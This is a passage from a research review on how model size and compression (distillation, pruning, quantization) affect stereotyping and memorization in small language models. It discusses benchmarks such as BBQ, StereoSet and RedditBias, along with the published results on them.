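| 400 million | 69.2% | 70.4% | 52.9% | 57.5% |
| 1 billion | 65.8% | 67.5% | 52.1% | 60.0% |

The smallest models score near chance, which is 50%, so their errors contain almost no information about bias. As the decoders got larger, they improved mainly on sentences where the stereotype helps, which resembles the pattern Tal and colleagues reported. The gap between these sentences and those where the stereotype doesn't help grew to about 8 points at one billion parameters. This is still less than twice its standard error, which is roughly 4.5 points if the two groups of sentences are treated as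 independent.

The encoders improved much more, and about equally on both kinds of sentence, so their errors did not become noticeably more stereotyped with size. Tal and colleagues also tested encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but fine-tuned them on sentence pairs first, whereas Weller and colleagues tested their models on Winogender without such training. On the easier task of predicting the pronoun itself, larger decoders chose male pronouns less often but still favoured them.

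## Stereotypes in current small language models

Researchers who study stereotypes in chat models often use multiple-choice questions about many social groups, with "unknown" as an option. Unlike most pronoun tests, these questions let a model decline to guess. But a model that can't follow the questions may also appear unbiased.

### The BBQ questions

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote 325 templates about age, religion, disability, physical appearance and other social differences, and expanded them into 58,492 questions. Each question comes in two forms:

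- **Ambiguous.** At a book club's first meeting, new members met two organizers, one aged 78 and one aged 22. Who was forgetful? The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown".
- **Disambiguated.** The text adds that the 78-year-old greeted everyone eagerly, while the 22-year-old held back after forgetting some members' names. Now the right answer is the 22-year-old.

Each form also has a reversed question ("Who was not forgetful?"). Without it, a model that preferred to name the older person regardless of the question would appear to link age with forgetfulness.

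Let $n_s$ be the number of answers that follow the stereotype and $n_a$ the number that go against it. Parrish and colleagues score the disambiguated questions as

$$s_{\text{dis}} = \frac{2n_s}{n_s+n_a} - 1$$

and the ambiguous ones as

$$s_{\text{amb}} = (1-\text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2n_s}{n_s+n_a} - 1\right),$$

using only the answers to that kind of question in each case. Scores run from −100% to 100%, and positive scores indicate stereotyping. On disambiguated questions the stereotype points to the right answer half the time, so a model that makes no mistakes scores zero.

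Every wrong answer to an ambiguous question names a person, so the second formula reduces to $(n_s-n_a)/n$, where $n$ is the number of questions. It measures how far stereotyped answers outnumber anti-stereotyped ones, not how many stereotyped answers the model gives.

| Invented model | "Unknown" (correct) | Follows stereotype | Goes against it | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, guessing at random | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
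| Larger, mostly correct | 240 | 45 | 15 | 10% |

The larger model scores worse, although it gives fewer than half as many stereotyped answers as the smaller one. Parrish and colleagues warned that a score near zero does not prove a model is unbiased.

Their own results have a similar pattern. On ambiguous questions, 56% of errors followed the stereotype in the base version of RoBERTa (about 125 million parameters), compared with 59% in the large version (355 million) and 76 to 77% in UnifiedQA (11 billion). As with Winogender, the share of errors that follow the stereotype can rise without their number rising. The two models also differ in more than size, because UnifiedQA was trained on eight question-answering datasets, while the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on only one.

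### Nine models that all looked fair

In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2026) use the term "vacuous neutrality" for cases where a model gets a low bias score by guessing, abstaining indiscriminately or sticking to one option. They tested nine instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Their framework has four stages, and a model must pass each one to reach the next.

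1. **Bias.** The BBQ scores should be close to zero.
2. **Utility.** The model should answer well, as measured by an F1 score.
3. **Ambiguity handling.** It should answer "unknown" about as often as that is correct, and should not favour one group over the other.
4. **Positional bias.** It should not favour an answer because of its letter.

All nine models passed the first stage, with scores mostly within 15 points of zero. Only two passed all four.

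| Model | Parameters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion | Failed on utility; strongly favoured answer A |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Failed on utility |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | Failed on utility |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | Failed on ambiguity; rarely answered "unknown" |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | Failed on ambiguity; rarely answered "unknown" |
| Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion each | Passed |

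The Qwen models had the most consistently neutral bias scores. But the published counts for the 3-billion-parameter version add up to 58,071 answers, of which 57,280 (98.6%) were A. The researchers had shuffled the options, so A was sometimes the stereotyped person, sometimes the other person and sometimes "unknown".

The Qwen models' F1 score of about 16% on ambiguous questions also fits this explanation. A model that always answers A is right a third of the time. If F1 is averaged over the three letters, such a model scores 50% for A and 0% for B and C, for an average of 17%.

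Even the measure of caution can be misleading. Manduru and Domeniconi divide the number of "unknown" answers by the number of questions for which "unknown" is correct. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.60 to 0.68, far better than the 0.09 to 0.29 of the larger Llama and Gemma models. But a model that always answered A would score about 0.67, because "unknown" is one of three options and the right answer to half the questions.

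In the questions about disability, the same model named the stereotyped group 154 times as often as the other group. This can't reflect a stereotype about disabled people, because the model answered A almost regardless of the question. The stereotyped group must have been option A far more often in that category. The bias score doesn't show how unevenly the model named the two groups, because naming the same group for both "Who understood?" and "Who did not understand?" cancels out.

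The Llama and Gemma models with 3 and 4 billion parameters failed for a different reason. Both answered well when the text contained the answer, but usually named someone even when it didn't. Their bias scores stayed low because some of these answers matched the stereotype and others contradicted it. A model with a low average score can therefore still give unfounded answers about the person described.

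Which models passed clearly depended on training as well as size. Four families had models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and these ranged from almost always choosing A to answering most ambiguous questions correctly.

### What happened after fine-tuning

Manduru and Domeniconi also fine-tuned all nine models with LoRA adapters for two passes through CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and then repeated the BBQ test. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model now scored between 82% and 98% on disambiguated questions, depending on the category, so it had evidently been large enough for the task and had failed earlier more because of how it responded to the prompt. The 0.5-billion-parameter version reached only 52% to 60%, so limited capacity is a more plausible explanation for its errors.

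Fine-tuning also made the models worse at answering "unknown". Phi-3.5-mini's score on ambiguous questions fell from over 90% to between 6% and 21%. CommonsenseQA questions always have an answer, so training on them may have taught the models never to abstain.

The table gives bias scores on ambiguous questions after fine-tuning, for three categories in which small models were especially biased.

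| Model | Parameters | Socioeconomic status | Gender identity | Physical appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 16.1% | 11.3% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 7.6% | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 5.1% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 4.0% | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 18.3% | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 5.8% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

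In each family, the largest model was less biased than the smallest in all three categories. In Llama and Gemma, both sizes still named a person almost every time, so greater caution can't explain the difference. The larger versions divided their unsupported answers more evenly between the stereotyped choice and its opposite. The trend did not extend to nationality and religion, where scores fell in some families and rose in others.

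These results are the study's clearest evidence that small models stereotype more, but they come from a single fine-tuning dataset and appeared only once the models had learned to answer in the required format. Meta and Google also made some of their small models partly by compressing or imitating larger ones, which could affect bias separately from size.

### Judging people alone or side by side

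A model may avoid a stereotype when asked about one person and follow it when forced to choose between two. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested this in 19 models of 4 to 117 billion parameters. In the isolated setting, the researchers might ask a model whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and ask the same about James in a separate prompt. In the comparative setting, the model had to choose either Mary or James. The researchers also swapped the order of the names and collected 25 answers to each prompt.

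They measured the difference in preference between two targets, such as a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical answer:

$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left(P^{+}(c)-P^{-}(c)\right),$$

where $C$ is the set of test cases and $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the model's preferences for the two targets. A gap of 0 means no overall preference, and a gap of 1 or −1 means that the model always favours the same target.

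For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gender gap on ambiguous BBQ questions was 0.02 in isolation and 0.26 in comparison. On RedditBias, a set of paired sentences, the gap was 0.13 in isolation and 0.75 in comparison. The difference between the two settings mostly disappeared when the text contained enough information to answer the question.

#### The correlation with size

To study model size, Marcuzzi and colleagues used six pairs of dense models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, each pair from the same family. The table gives the correlation between parameter count and the absolute value of the gap. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

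| Setting and group | StereoSet | RedditBias | BBQ | DiscrimEvalGen | DecodingTrust-Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared, gender | 0.69* | 0.71* | 0.20 | 0.82* | 0.33 |
| Compared, race | 0.80* | 0.63* | 0.41 | 0.84* | 0.02 |
| Compared, religion | 0.73* | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69* | 0.59* |
| Alone, gender | 0.68* | 0.46 | −0.24 | 0.02 | −0.35 |
| Alone, race | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
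| Alone, religion | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.07 | −0.37 | 0.46 |

Nine of the 15 correlations were significant in the comparative setting, compared with one of 15 in the isolated setting. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that comparative bias grows with model size, but what grew was different on each test.

On StereoSet and RedditBias, the model had to pick which of two sentences described a more unusual situation, and it counted as biased if it picked the anti-stereotypical one. Like the fill-in-the-blank sentences about plumbers, this tests only whether a model has learned an association.

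In DiscrimEvalGen, models are asked to choose who should receive an advantage, such as priority for a service. Most models favoured women over men, so the strong correlation for gender means that larger models favoured women more. This correlation depends heavily on two related models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason. Recalculating it from the published scores without these two models reduces it from 0.82 to about 0.26. The gender correlations for StereoSet and RedditBias are still strong without these two models, at about 0.76 and 0.82.

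BBQ comes closest to measuring stereotype reliance as defined earlier, because it tests whether a model attributes a trait to a person without evidence. None of its correlations in the table was significant. The gender gap grew with size in four of the six pairs; in Llama 3.1, for example, it rose from 0.19 at 8 billion parameters to 0.26 at 70 billion. But in Qwen2.5 it shrank from 0.11 at 14 billion to 0.06 at 32 billion.

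When mixture-of-experts models were included, bringing the total to 19 models, the DiscrimEvalGen correlations with total parameter count were no longer significant, but the correlations with the number of parameters active for each token were between 0.69 and 0.84.

#### Reasoning and the option not to answer

The models in these tests reasoned step by step before answering. When they had to answer immediately, most of the comparative gaps became much smaller. On RedditBias, the gender gap for the 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 0.75 to 0.22. Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that larger models may show more comparative bias partly because they are better at reasoning toward a justification and partly because they memorize more stereotypes. They did not test either explanation directly.

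Forcing a choice also prevents a model from declining to answer, which is what a careful model should do. When the researchers added "Prefer not to answer" to the gender questions in BBQ, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose it 70% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version chose it 93% of the time. The larger model therefore gave a stereotyped answer at most 7% of the time, and the smaller one at most 30%.

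Marcuzzi and colleagues rightly warn that a model that often abstains can still have a preference, since the answers it does give may be skewed. But in an application that allows "unknown", the number of stereotyped answers matters as well as the preference. A developer who needs a shortlist of job applicants can reduce the risk of stereotyping by asking the model to assess each applicant separately against the same criteria.

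### Open and hidden racial stereotypes

Comparison also affects judgments based on how someone writes, as *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found with pairs of tweets in two varieties of English. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues introduced the method in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They gave models tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and versions of the same tweets in standardized American English. The models then predicted adjectives to describe the writer, from prompts that did not mention race.

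For an adjective $x$, the association with African American English is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x\mid a_i)}{p(x\mid s_i)},$$

where $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the two versions of tweet $i$. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the first version and 0.01 after the second, that pair contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The strength of the covert stereotype is the average $q$ for adjectives that Americans associated with African Americans in a 1933 study, minus the average for other adjectives. To measure overt stereotypes, the researchers replaced the tweets with explicit descriptions of people as Black or white.

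Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Larger models predicted African American English better and had weaker overt stereotypes, but their covert stereotypes were stronger. Covert stereotypes also affected the models' decisions. When given only a defendant's tweet and told that the person had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% of the time if it was in standardized English.

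The size trend is hard to separate from differences in training. The largest of the four size classes, above 10 billion parameters, contained only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These were also the only two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training. The next largest model, a version of T5, had 3 billion parameters.

Comparing GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, helps separate the effects of model size and human feedback. The overt stereotype score was 0.135 for GPT-3 and −0.119 for GPT-3.5, a significant difference. The covert score was 0.153 for GPT-3 and 0.187 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Human feedback can therefore explain much of the fall in overt stereotyping in the largest class, but it explains the rise in covert stereotyping less convincingly.

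T5, which was trained without human feedback, also shows a hint of a size effect. Like the other models, its larger versions chose the death penalty more often for speakers of African American English, but the base version, with about 220 million parameters, did not. This is one exception on one task, and the smaller model may have been less sensitive to dialect.

Newer work still finds covert prejudice, but gives less support to the idea that it grows with size. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) asked ten models for housing-related judgments of people who wrote in different varieties of English. Every model associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Finding the prejudice in all ten models does not establish a trend with size.

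Some of the causes lie in the training process. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training sets. Reward models, which score answers during human-feedback training, also tend to give lower scores to the dialect. Making a model larger does not change the makeup of the training data or how reward models score the dialect.

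The fall in overt stereotyping in larger models may depend on how researchers test for it. In tests by Marcuzzi and colleagues that named racial groups openly or used sentences about them, larger models had stronger preferences on StereoSet and RedditBias. All 12 models had further training after pretraining, so the presence or absence of that training can't explain the trend.

### Stereotypes in stories

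Models that avoid stereotypes in multiple-choice tests may still use them in ordinary writing. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models for about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and left the model to invent the rest. The researchers then looked for traits that appeared with each fact at least twice as often as expected by chance.

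A panel of 247 people in the UK rated the associations that the models produced, and the researchers classified 118 as harmful. Even the least biased models produced 20 to 30 of these. All 23 models gave low-income characters little education more often than chance would predict, and all linked non-binary characters with jobs in the arts. The models also produced associations that they themselves rated as harmful when asked directly.

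Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that harmful associations occur regardless of model size. This finding doesn't cover how strong the associations are, because a trait that is twice as common as expected counts the same as one that is ten times as common. Two models with the same count can therefore differ considerably. Models from the same developer also differed. About 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men. Size alone may not explain this difference, since the two models also belong to different releases.

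### Models trained on very little text

Another way to test whether weaker models are less biased is to compare models trained on different amounts of text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) studied models from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. The challenge's limit of 100 million words is on training text, not parameters. For comparison, the paper's reconstruction of BERT's training data contained about 3 billion tokens.

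One study measured stereotyping in nine BabyLMs and 16 standard models with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which compare a model's preference for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical text. It measured ability with tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. More capable models were more biased in both groups, with a correlation of 0.83 among the BabyLMs and 0.75 among the standard models. The BabyLM figure is imprecise because it comes from only nine models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.96.

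The two groups therefore follow a similar pattern, even though one was trained on far less text. This suggests that learned associations depend on a model's ability, however it was gained, and that parameter count matters partly because more parameters usually improve ability. These tests have no "unknown" option, so they can't show whether a more capable model would also be better at not applying a stereotype it has learned.

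Trhlik and colleagues also followed one BabyLM during training. It picked up bias early, while its language ability continued to improve more gradually. A model can learn who usually appears in which role with less capacity and training than it needs to master a language.

The researchers then changed the training text but kept the architecture. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus 59% larger. The new model ended training with clearly less bias and almost the same language ability. Duplicating an equal number of random sentences instead reduced bias only slightly, so most of the improvement came from balancing the text.

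## Models made small by distillation, pruning and quantization

Findings from comparing models trained at different sizes may not hold for a small model made from a larger one. Developers make such models by pruning or quantizing the large model, or by distillation, which trains a new, smaller network to imitate it.

### How the three methods work

In distillation, the large model is the teacher and the small one the student. Ordinary training compares a model's prediction with the token that actually came next. Distillation compares it with the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher computes a score $z_i$ for token $i$, its probability for that token is

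$$P_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a number that the developer chooses. The same formula turns the student's scores into probabilities $Q_i$, and the loss at each position in the text is

$$L = T^2 \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose a discharge letter says that a patient went home on a Tuesday. Ordinary training pushes the model towards "Tuesday" alone. In distillation, a teacher that has not memorized the letter might give each of the five weekdays a probability of 0.2, so the student learns that a weekday comes next but not which one. A teacher that has memorized it might give "Tuesday" 0.96 and the other days 0.01 each, which can pass the detail to the student. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 0.71 and 0.07, which gives the alternatives more influence on the loss.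 A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would still recover the 0.96, but a small student may not be able to.

The simplest form of pruning removes the parameters closest to zero by setting them to zero, often in stages during training so that the others can adjust. Training then mostly corrects the errors that add most to the average loss, which come from common examples. Some methods for language models also use a sample of text to estimate which parameters matter, so they may remove a parameter that matters only for text unlike the sample.

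Quantization rounds each parameter $x$ to one of $2^b$ values, where $b$ is the number of bits:

$$x \;\to\; s \cdot \mathrm{round}(x/s).$$

Here $s$ is the distance between neighbouring values. Four bits allow 16 values, for example from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, so 0.234 becomes 0.2. Eight bits allow 256 values over the same range, with a rounding error of at most 0.003. Such errors can change the model's answer when two answers are almost equally probable, but rarely do when one is much more probable than the rest. Near-ties are probably more common in rare cases, since the model learned them from few examples.

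In experiments with random strings, models memorized 3.6 bits of training data per parameter. A 4-bit parameter can still hold that much, so 4-bit quantization need not erase memorized text, but a 1-bit parameter is too small. This is only a theoretical limit, and the quantization studies described below measured bias, not whether training data could be extracted.

### What a distilled model memorizes

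Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on models of the same size. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million 256-token sequences from FineWeb, a collection of web text. They trained two copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia on the same sequences with similar amounts of computation. The student copy learned from the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 2, while the baseline copy learned from the text itself.

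The researchers used the usual exact-match test, in which a model is given the 50-token opening of a training passage and must reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. They repeated the experiment with WikiText, with synthetic text from Nemotron-CC-v2 and with two other model families.

| Models and data | Teacher | Baseline | Student | Baseline ÷ student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, FineWeb | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 2.4 |
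| Pythia, WikiText | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% | 2.1 |
| Pythia, Nemotron-CC-v2 | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% | 7.6 |
| OLMo 2, FineWeb | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% | 4.4 |
| Qwen-3, FineWeb | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% | 3.3 |

Distillation at least halved memorization in every case. By the power law for fine-tuning on code, halving memorization without distillation would require shrinking the model to one-fifth of its size. Distillation also reduced near-matches, from 1,104 sequences to 502 in the Pythia models on FineWeb.

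The students also predicted new text better than the baselines. Borkar and colleagues write that the student recovers 78% of the teacher's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. That figure matches the perplexities for OLMo 2, but for Pythia on FineWeb the student recovered only about a fifth of the advantage, with a perplexity of 17.3 against 17.7 for the baseline and 15.7 for the teacher.

#### What passed from the teacher

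A student could memorize less overall and still learn secrets from its teacher that a model of its size would not otherwise have learned. To check for this, Borkar and colleagues examined 1,955 sequences that the Pythia teacher had memorized and the baseline had not. The student had memorized 18 of them, or 0.9%.

Those 18 made up 2.5% of everything the student memorized. The share was 9% for Pythia on WikiText, 13% for OLMo 2 and 27% for Qwen-3. For Qwen-3, this comes to roughly 700 sequences in a million, which is less than 3% of what only the teacher had memorized, but 700 exposed records would still matter to a hospital.

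The baseline also memorized nearly all the other sequences that students memorized. In the main experiment, the teacher and baseline had both memorized 676 of the 706 sequences that the student memorized. These were predictable texts that a standard compression program could shrink a lot. Duplication does not explain the memorization, because the training set contained no repeated sequences. Models from different families all memorized text of this kind, but Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen-3 had no memorized sequences in common.

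Distillation mainly reduced memorization of harder text. The student never memorized 494 sequences that the baseline memorized in all three of its training runs. On sequences like these, both models made uncertain predictions, but the baseline still gave the correct tokens a high probability, while the student gave them a lower one. Borkar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training forces a small model to memorize text it cannot model well, while distillation lets it stay uncertain. This is a likely way for a student to keep common patterns and lose rare details.

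The remaining memorization was easy to predict. A classifier using only the teacher's perplexity and the compressed length of each text found every memorized sequence in its test sets, and 99.4% of the sequences it flagged were correct. But the test sets contained one memorized sequence for every three others, whereas the full data contained one for every 1,400. At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier would flag about 2,000 non-memorized sequences along with the 706 memorized ones. Removing all 2,700 would still discard less than 0.3% of the million sequences. When the researchers removed only the 706 memorized sequences and repeated the distillation, the new student memorized only four sequences.

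In a smaller test on pretraining data, the distilled model also memorized less. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia student memorized 0.06% of about a million sequences after five passes of distillation, compared with 0.27% for the ordinary Pythia model of that size, which was trained on them once.

#### Learning from the teacher's text

Soft distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, but many commercial models don't provide these in full. A developer can then use hard distillation, which trains the student on text the teacher generates. Borkar and colleagues gave the Pythia teacher the first 50 tokens of each sequence, had it generate the next 206, and trained a student on the result.

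The hard-distilled student also memorized 0.07% of the sequences, about 70% of which the soft-distilled student had memorized too. But it inherited 50 sequences that only the teacher had memorized, while the soft-distilled student inherited 18. This makes sense because the hard-distilled student trains on text the teacher writes, which reproduces a passage's real ending only if the teacher has memorized it.

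#### A less uniform result

*From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025) found much higher rates of memorization and a benefit that varied with model size and training method. Singh fine-tuned a teacher model, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 10,000 instructions and answers, then trained three smaller GPT-2 models in four ways. The table gives the share of 3,000 training answers that each model reproduced word for word. The teacher reproduced 65.4%.

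| Student parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | Soft distillation | Hard distillation | Reverse distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 52.3% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| 340 million | 43.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| 120 million | 33.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |

Reverse distillation swaps the places of the teacher and student in the loss, which penalizes the student for giving high probability to text to which the teacher gives low probability. It reduced memorization the most at every size. Soft distillation worked well in the two smaller students but barely helped the largest. Singh describes adding the ordinary loss to soft distillation, so the students also trained directly on the real answers, which the largest student had the most capacity to store.

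Exact matching may also overstate the benefit of distillation. The smallest hard-distilled student reproduced far fewer answers exactly than its fine-tuned counterpart, but its answers shared more words with the training answers (a score of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the fine-tuned model). The study used a single dataset and does not report variation between runs.

In both studies, the students trained on the same examples as their teachers. Borkar and colleagues contrast their work with earlier research on machine translation, which found that students usually inherited what their teachers had memorized. So distillation lowers the risk of extraction in the settings tested here, but a developer still needs to test the finished student.

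### Pruned face classifiers

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), an early study of compression and social groups, trained image networks to recognize blond hair in the CelebA portraits, where blond men are rare. It deleted 30% to 99% of the networks' parameters during training. Deleting 95% reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the added errors were spread unevenly across groups. The table shows error rates before and after pruning, with the pruned rates calculated from the published relative increases.

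| Error | Group | Unpruned | 95% pruned | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called blond, but not blond | All men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 50% |
| Called blond, but not blond | Older men | 1.12% | 2.26% | 102% |
| Called blond, but not blond | Women | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6% |
| Blond, but called not blond | All men | 62.7% | 67.9% | 8% |
| Blond, but called not blond | Older men | 66.9% | 71.5% | 7% |
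| Blond, but called not blond | Women | 19.1% | 26.8% | 40% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning sacrifices accuracy on rare attributes to preserve overall performance. The relative increases in false positives for men, especially older men, support this. In percentage points, however, the largest rise in the table is for blond women, who are not the rarest group. Overall error rose by about a quarter among both men and women.

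The explanation also only partly fits the errors. If blond men are rare in the training data, a pruned classifier would be expected to miss more of them, and it did. But it also called more dark-haired men blond, which the rarity of blond men would not lead one to expect. The unpruned network already missed almost two thirds of blond men, so most of the harm to them came before compression. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) similarly found that unpruned CelebA classifiers, like pruned ones, exaggerated correlations in their training data.

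Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and looked for images on which the most common answer changed. They found 555 such images after 30% pruning and 5,057 after 95%, but only about 400 after 8-bit quantization. Images with rare attributes were overrepresented among the changed images. Accuracy on the changed images was mostly around 50%, so many were hard cases.

### Bias in quantized language models

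Quantized language models show a similar pattern of small average effects and many changed answers. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested two ordinary chat models and two reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the ordinary models under AWQ, a common quantization method. The bias scores are for ambiguous BBQ questions. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

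| Bits per parameter | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, bias | Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU | Qwen2.5 14B, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 63.1% | 3.8% | 79.7% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 62.0% | 5.7% | 79.9% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 7.0% | 78.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 74.6% | 2.2% |

At 3 bits, Llama lost much of its general ability, which could explain some of the added bias. At 4 bits, it lost none of that ability on this test, yet its bias score nearly doubled. The Qwen model's bias score hardly changed, but this does not show that having 14 billion parameters protects a model, because the score of the reasoning model built on the same Qwen family, with the same number of parameters, rose from 2.6% to 4.3% at 3 bits.

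Tests of association gave the opposite result. On RedditBias, the unquantized Llama gave the stereotypical sentence the higher probability in 73.4% of pairs, and the 3-bit version did so in 66.7%. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization had lowered the probabilities of both kinds of sentence, so the drop reflected less certainty rather than less bias. In another test, where models chose who should receive an advantage, stronger quantization made all four models less likely to choose "Prefer not to answer".

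#### Answers that change in both directions

Quantization can change many of a model's answers without changing its average bias score. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with five quantized versions of each on 13 bias tests. On BBQ, about 13 to 14% of answers changed even where the overall score did not change significantly. Answers that the original model gave with little confidence were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

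Storing parameters in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias measures, compared with 9 to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of change rose with model size on some tests and fell on others.

Effects on particular groups could be large. On BBQ, biased answers about men rose by 18.6% in one 4-bit version of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while those about short people fell by 14.1% in a 4-bit version of the 14-billion-parameter model. These are the extremes among many combinations of group, model and method, so chance probably explains part of their size, but they still give developers a reason to check each group separately.

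#### How the scoring affects the result

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found much smaller changes in eight models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After 4-bit quantization, accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions changed significantly in only two models. It rose by 2.6 points in the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 and fell by 0.8 points in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. At most 3.1% of answers changed between right and wrong.

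The two studies counted different things. The models tested by Hua and colleagues almost never gave "unknown" a high probability, so most of the changed BBQ answers must have been switches from one person to the other. Abbas and colleagues would not have counted such a switch, because both answers are wrong, but it could still move an unfounded accusation from one person to the other.

How often a model answers "unknown" depends on how researchers score its answers. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chose "unknown" for 0.6% of ambiguous questions when Abbas and colleagues scored the probability of each answer's text, and for 47.8% when they listed the answers as A, B and C and scored the letters. Quantization to 4 bits also changed how strongly every model favoured the first option. Across several tests, the effects of quantization under the two ways of scoring had a correlation of only 0.10,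 although measurement noise would have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.77. The improvement in SmolLM2 was significant under only one of five scoring rules.

With a popular 8-bit quantization method, answers also depended on which other questions were in the same batch. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8 to 6.4% of answers on a test of factual accuracy, which in some models was more than the switch to 8 bits had changed. Anyone comparing single answers before and after 8-bit quantization can therefore mistake an effect of batching for a change in bias.

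### Compressed models against models trained small

When memory is limited, a developer has to choose between a small model and a compressed larger one. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 0.75 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which is less than a model with 0.5 billion parameters takes up at 16 bits. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models trained at 360 to 500 million parameters with quantized versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

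The study used TrustLLM, a collection of tests in which higher scores are better. Its fairness tests cover disparaging judgments, biased representation of groups and preferences on subjective questions. Its privacy tests measure whether a model agrees with statements about using private information and how it responds to scenarios involving privacy. These privacy tests do not measure leakage, so a model could score well and still reproduce its training data. The overall score also includes ethics and robustness.

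| Model | Parameters | Bits | Fairness | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | unquantized | 47.5% | 48.6% | 51.9% |
| MobiLlama | 500 million | unquantized | 45.7% | 32.3% | 45.5% |
| H2O-Danube3 | 500 million | unquantized | 43.3% | 29.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | unquantized | 49.0% | 27.6% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 4 (GPTQ) | 69.1% | 40.4% | 63.9% |
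| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 4 (GPTQ) | 29.8% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 4 (GPTQ) | 29.2% | 40.2% | 55.3% |

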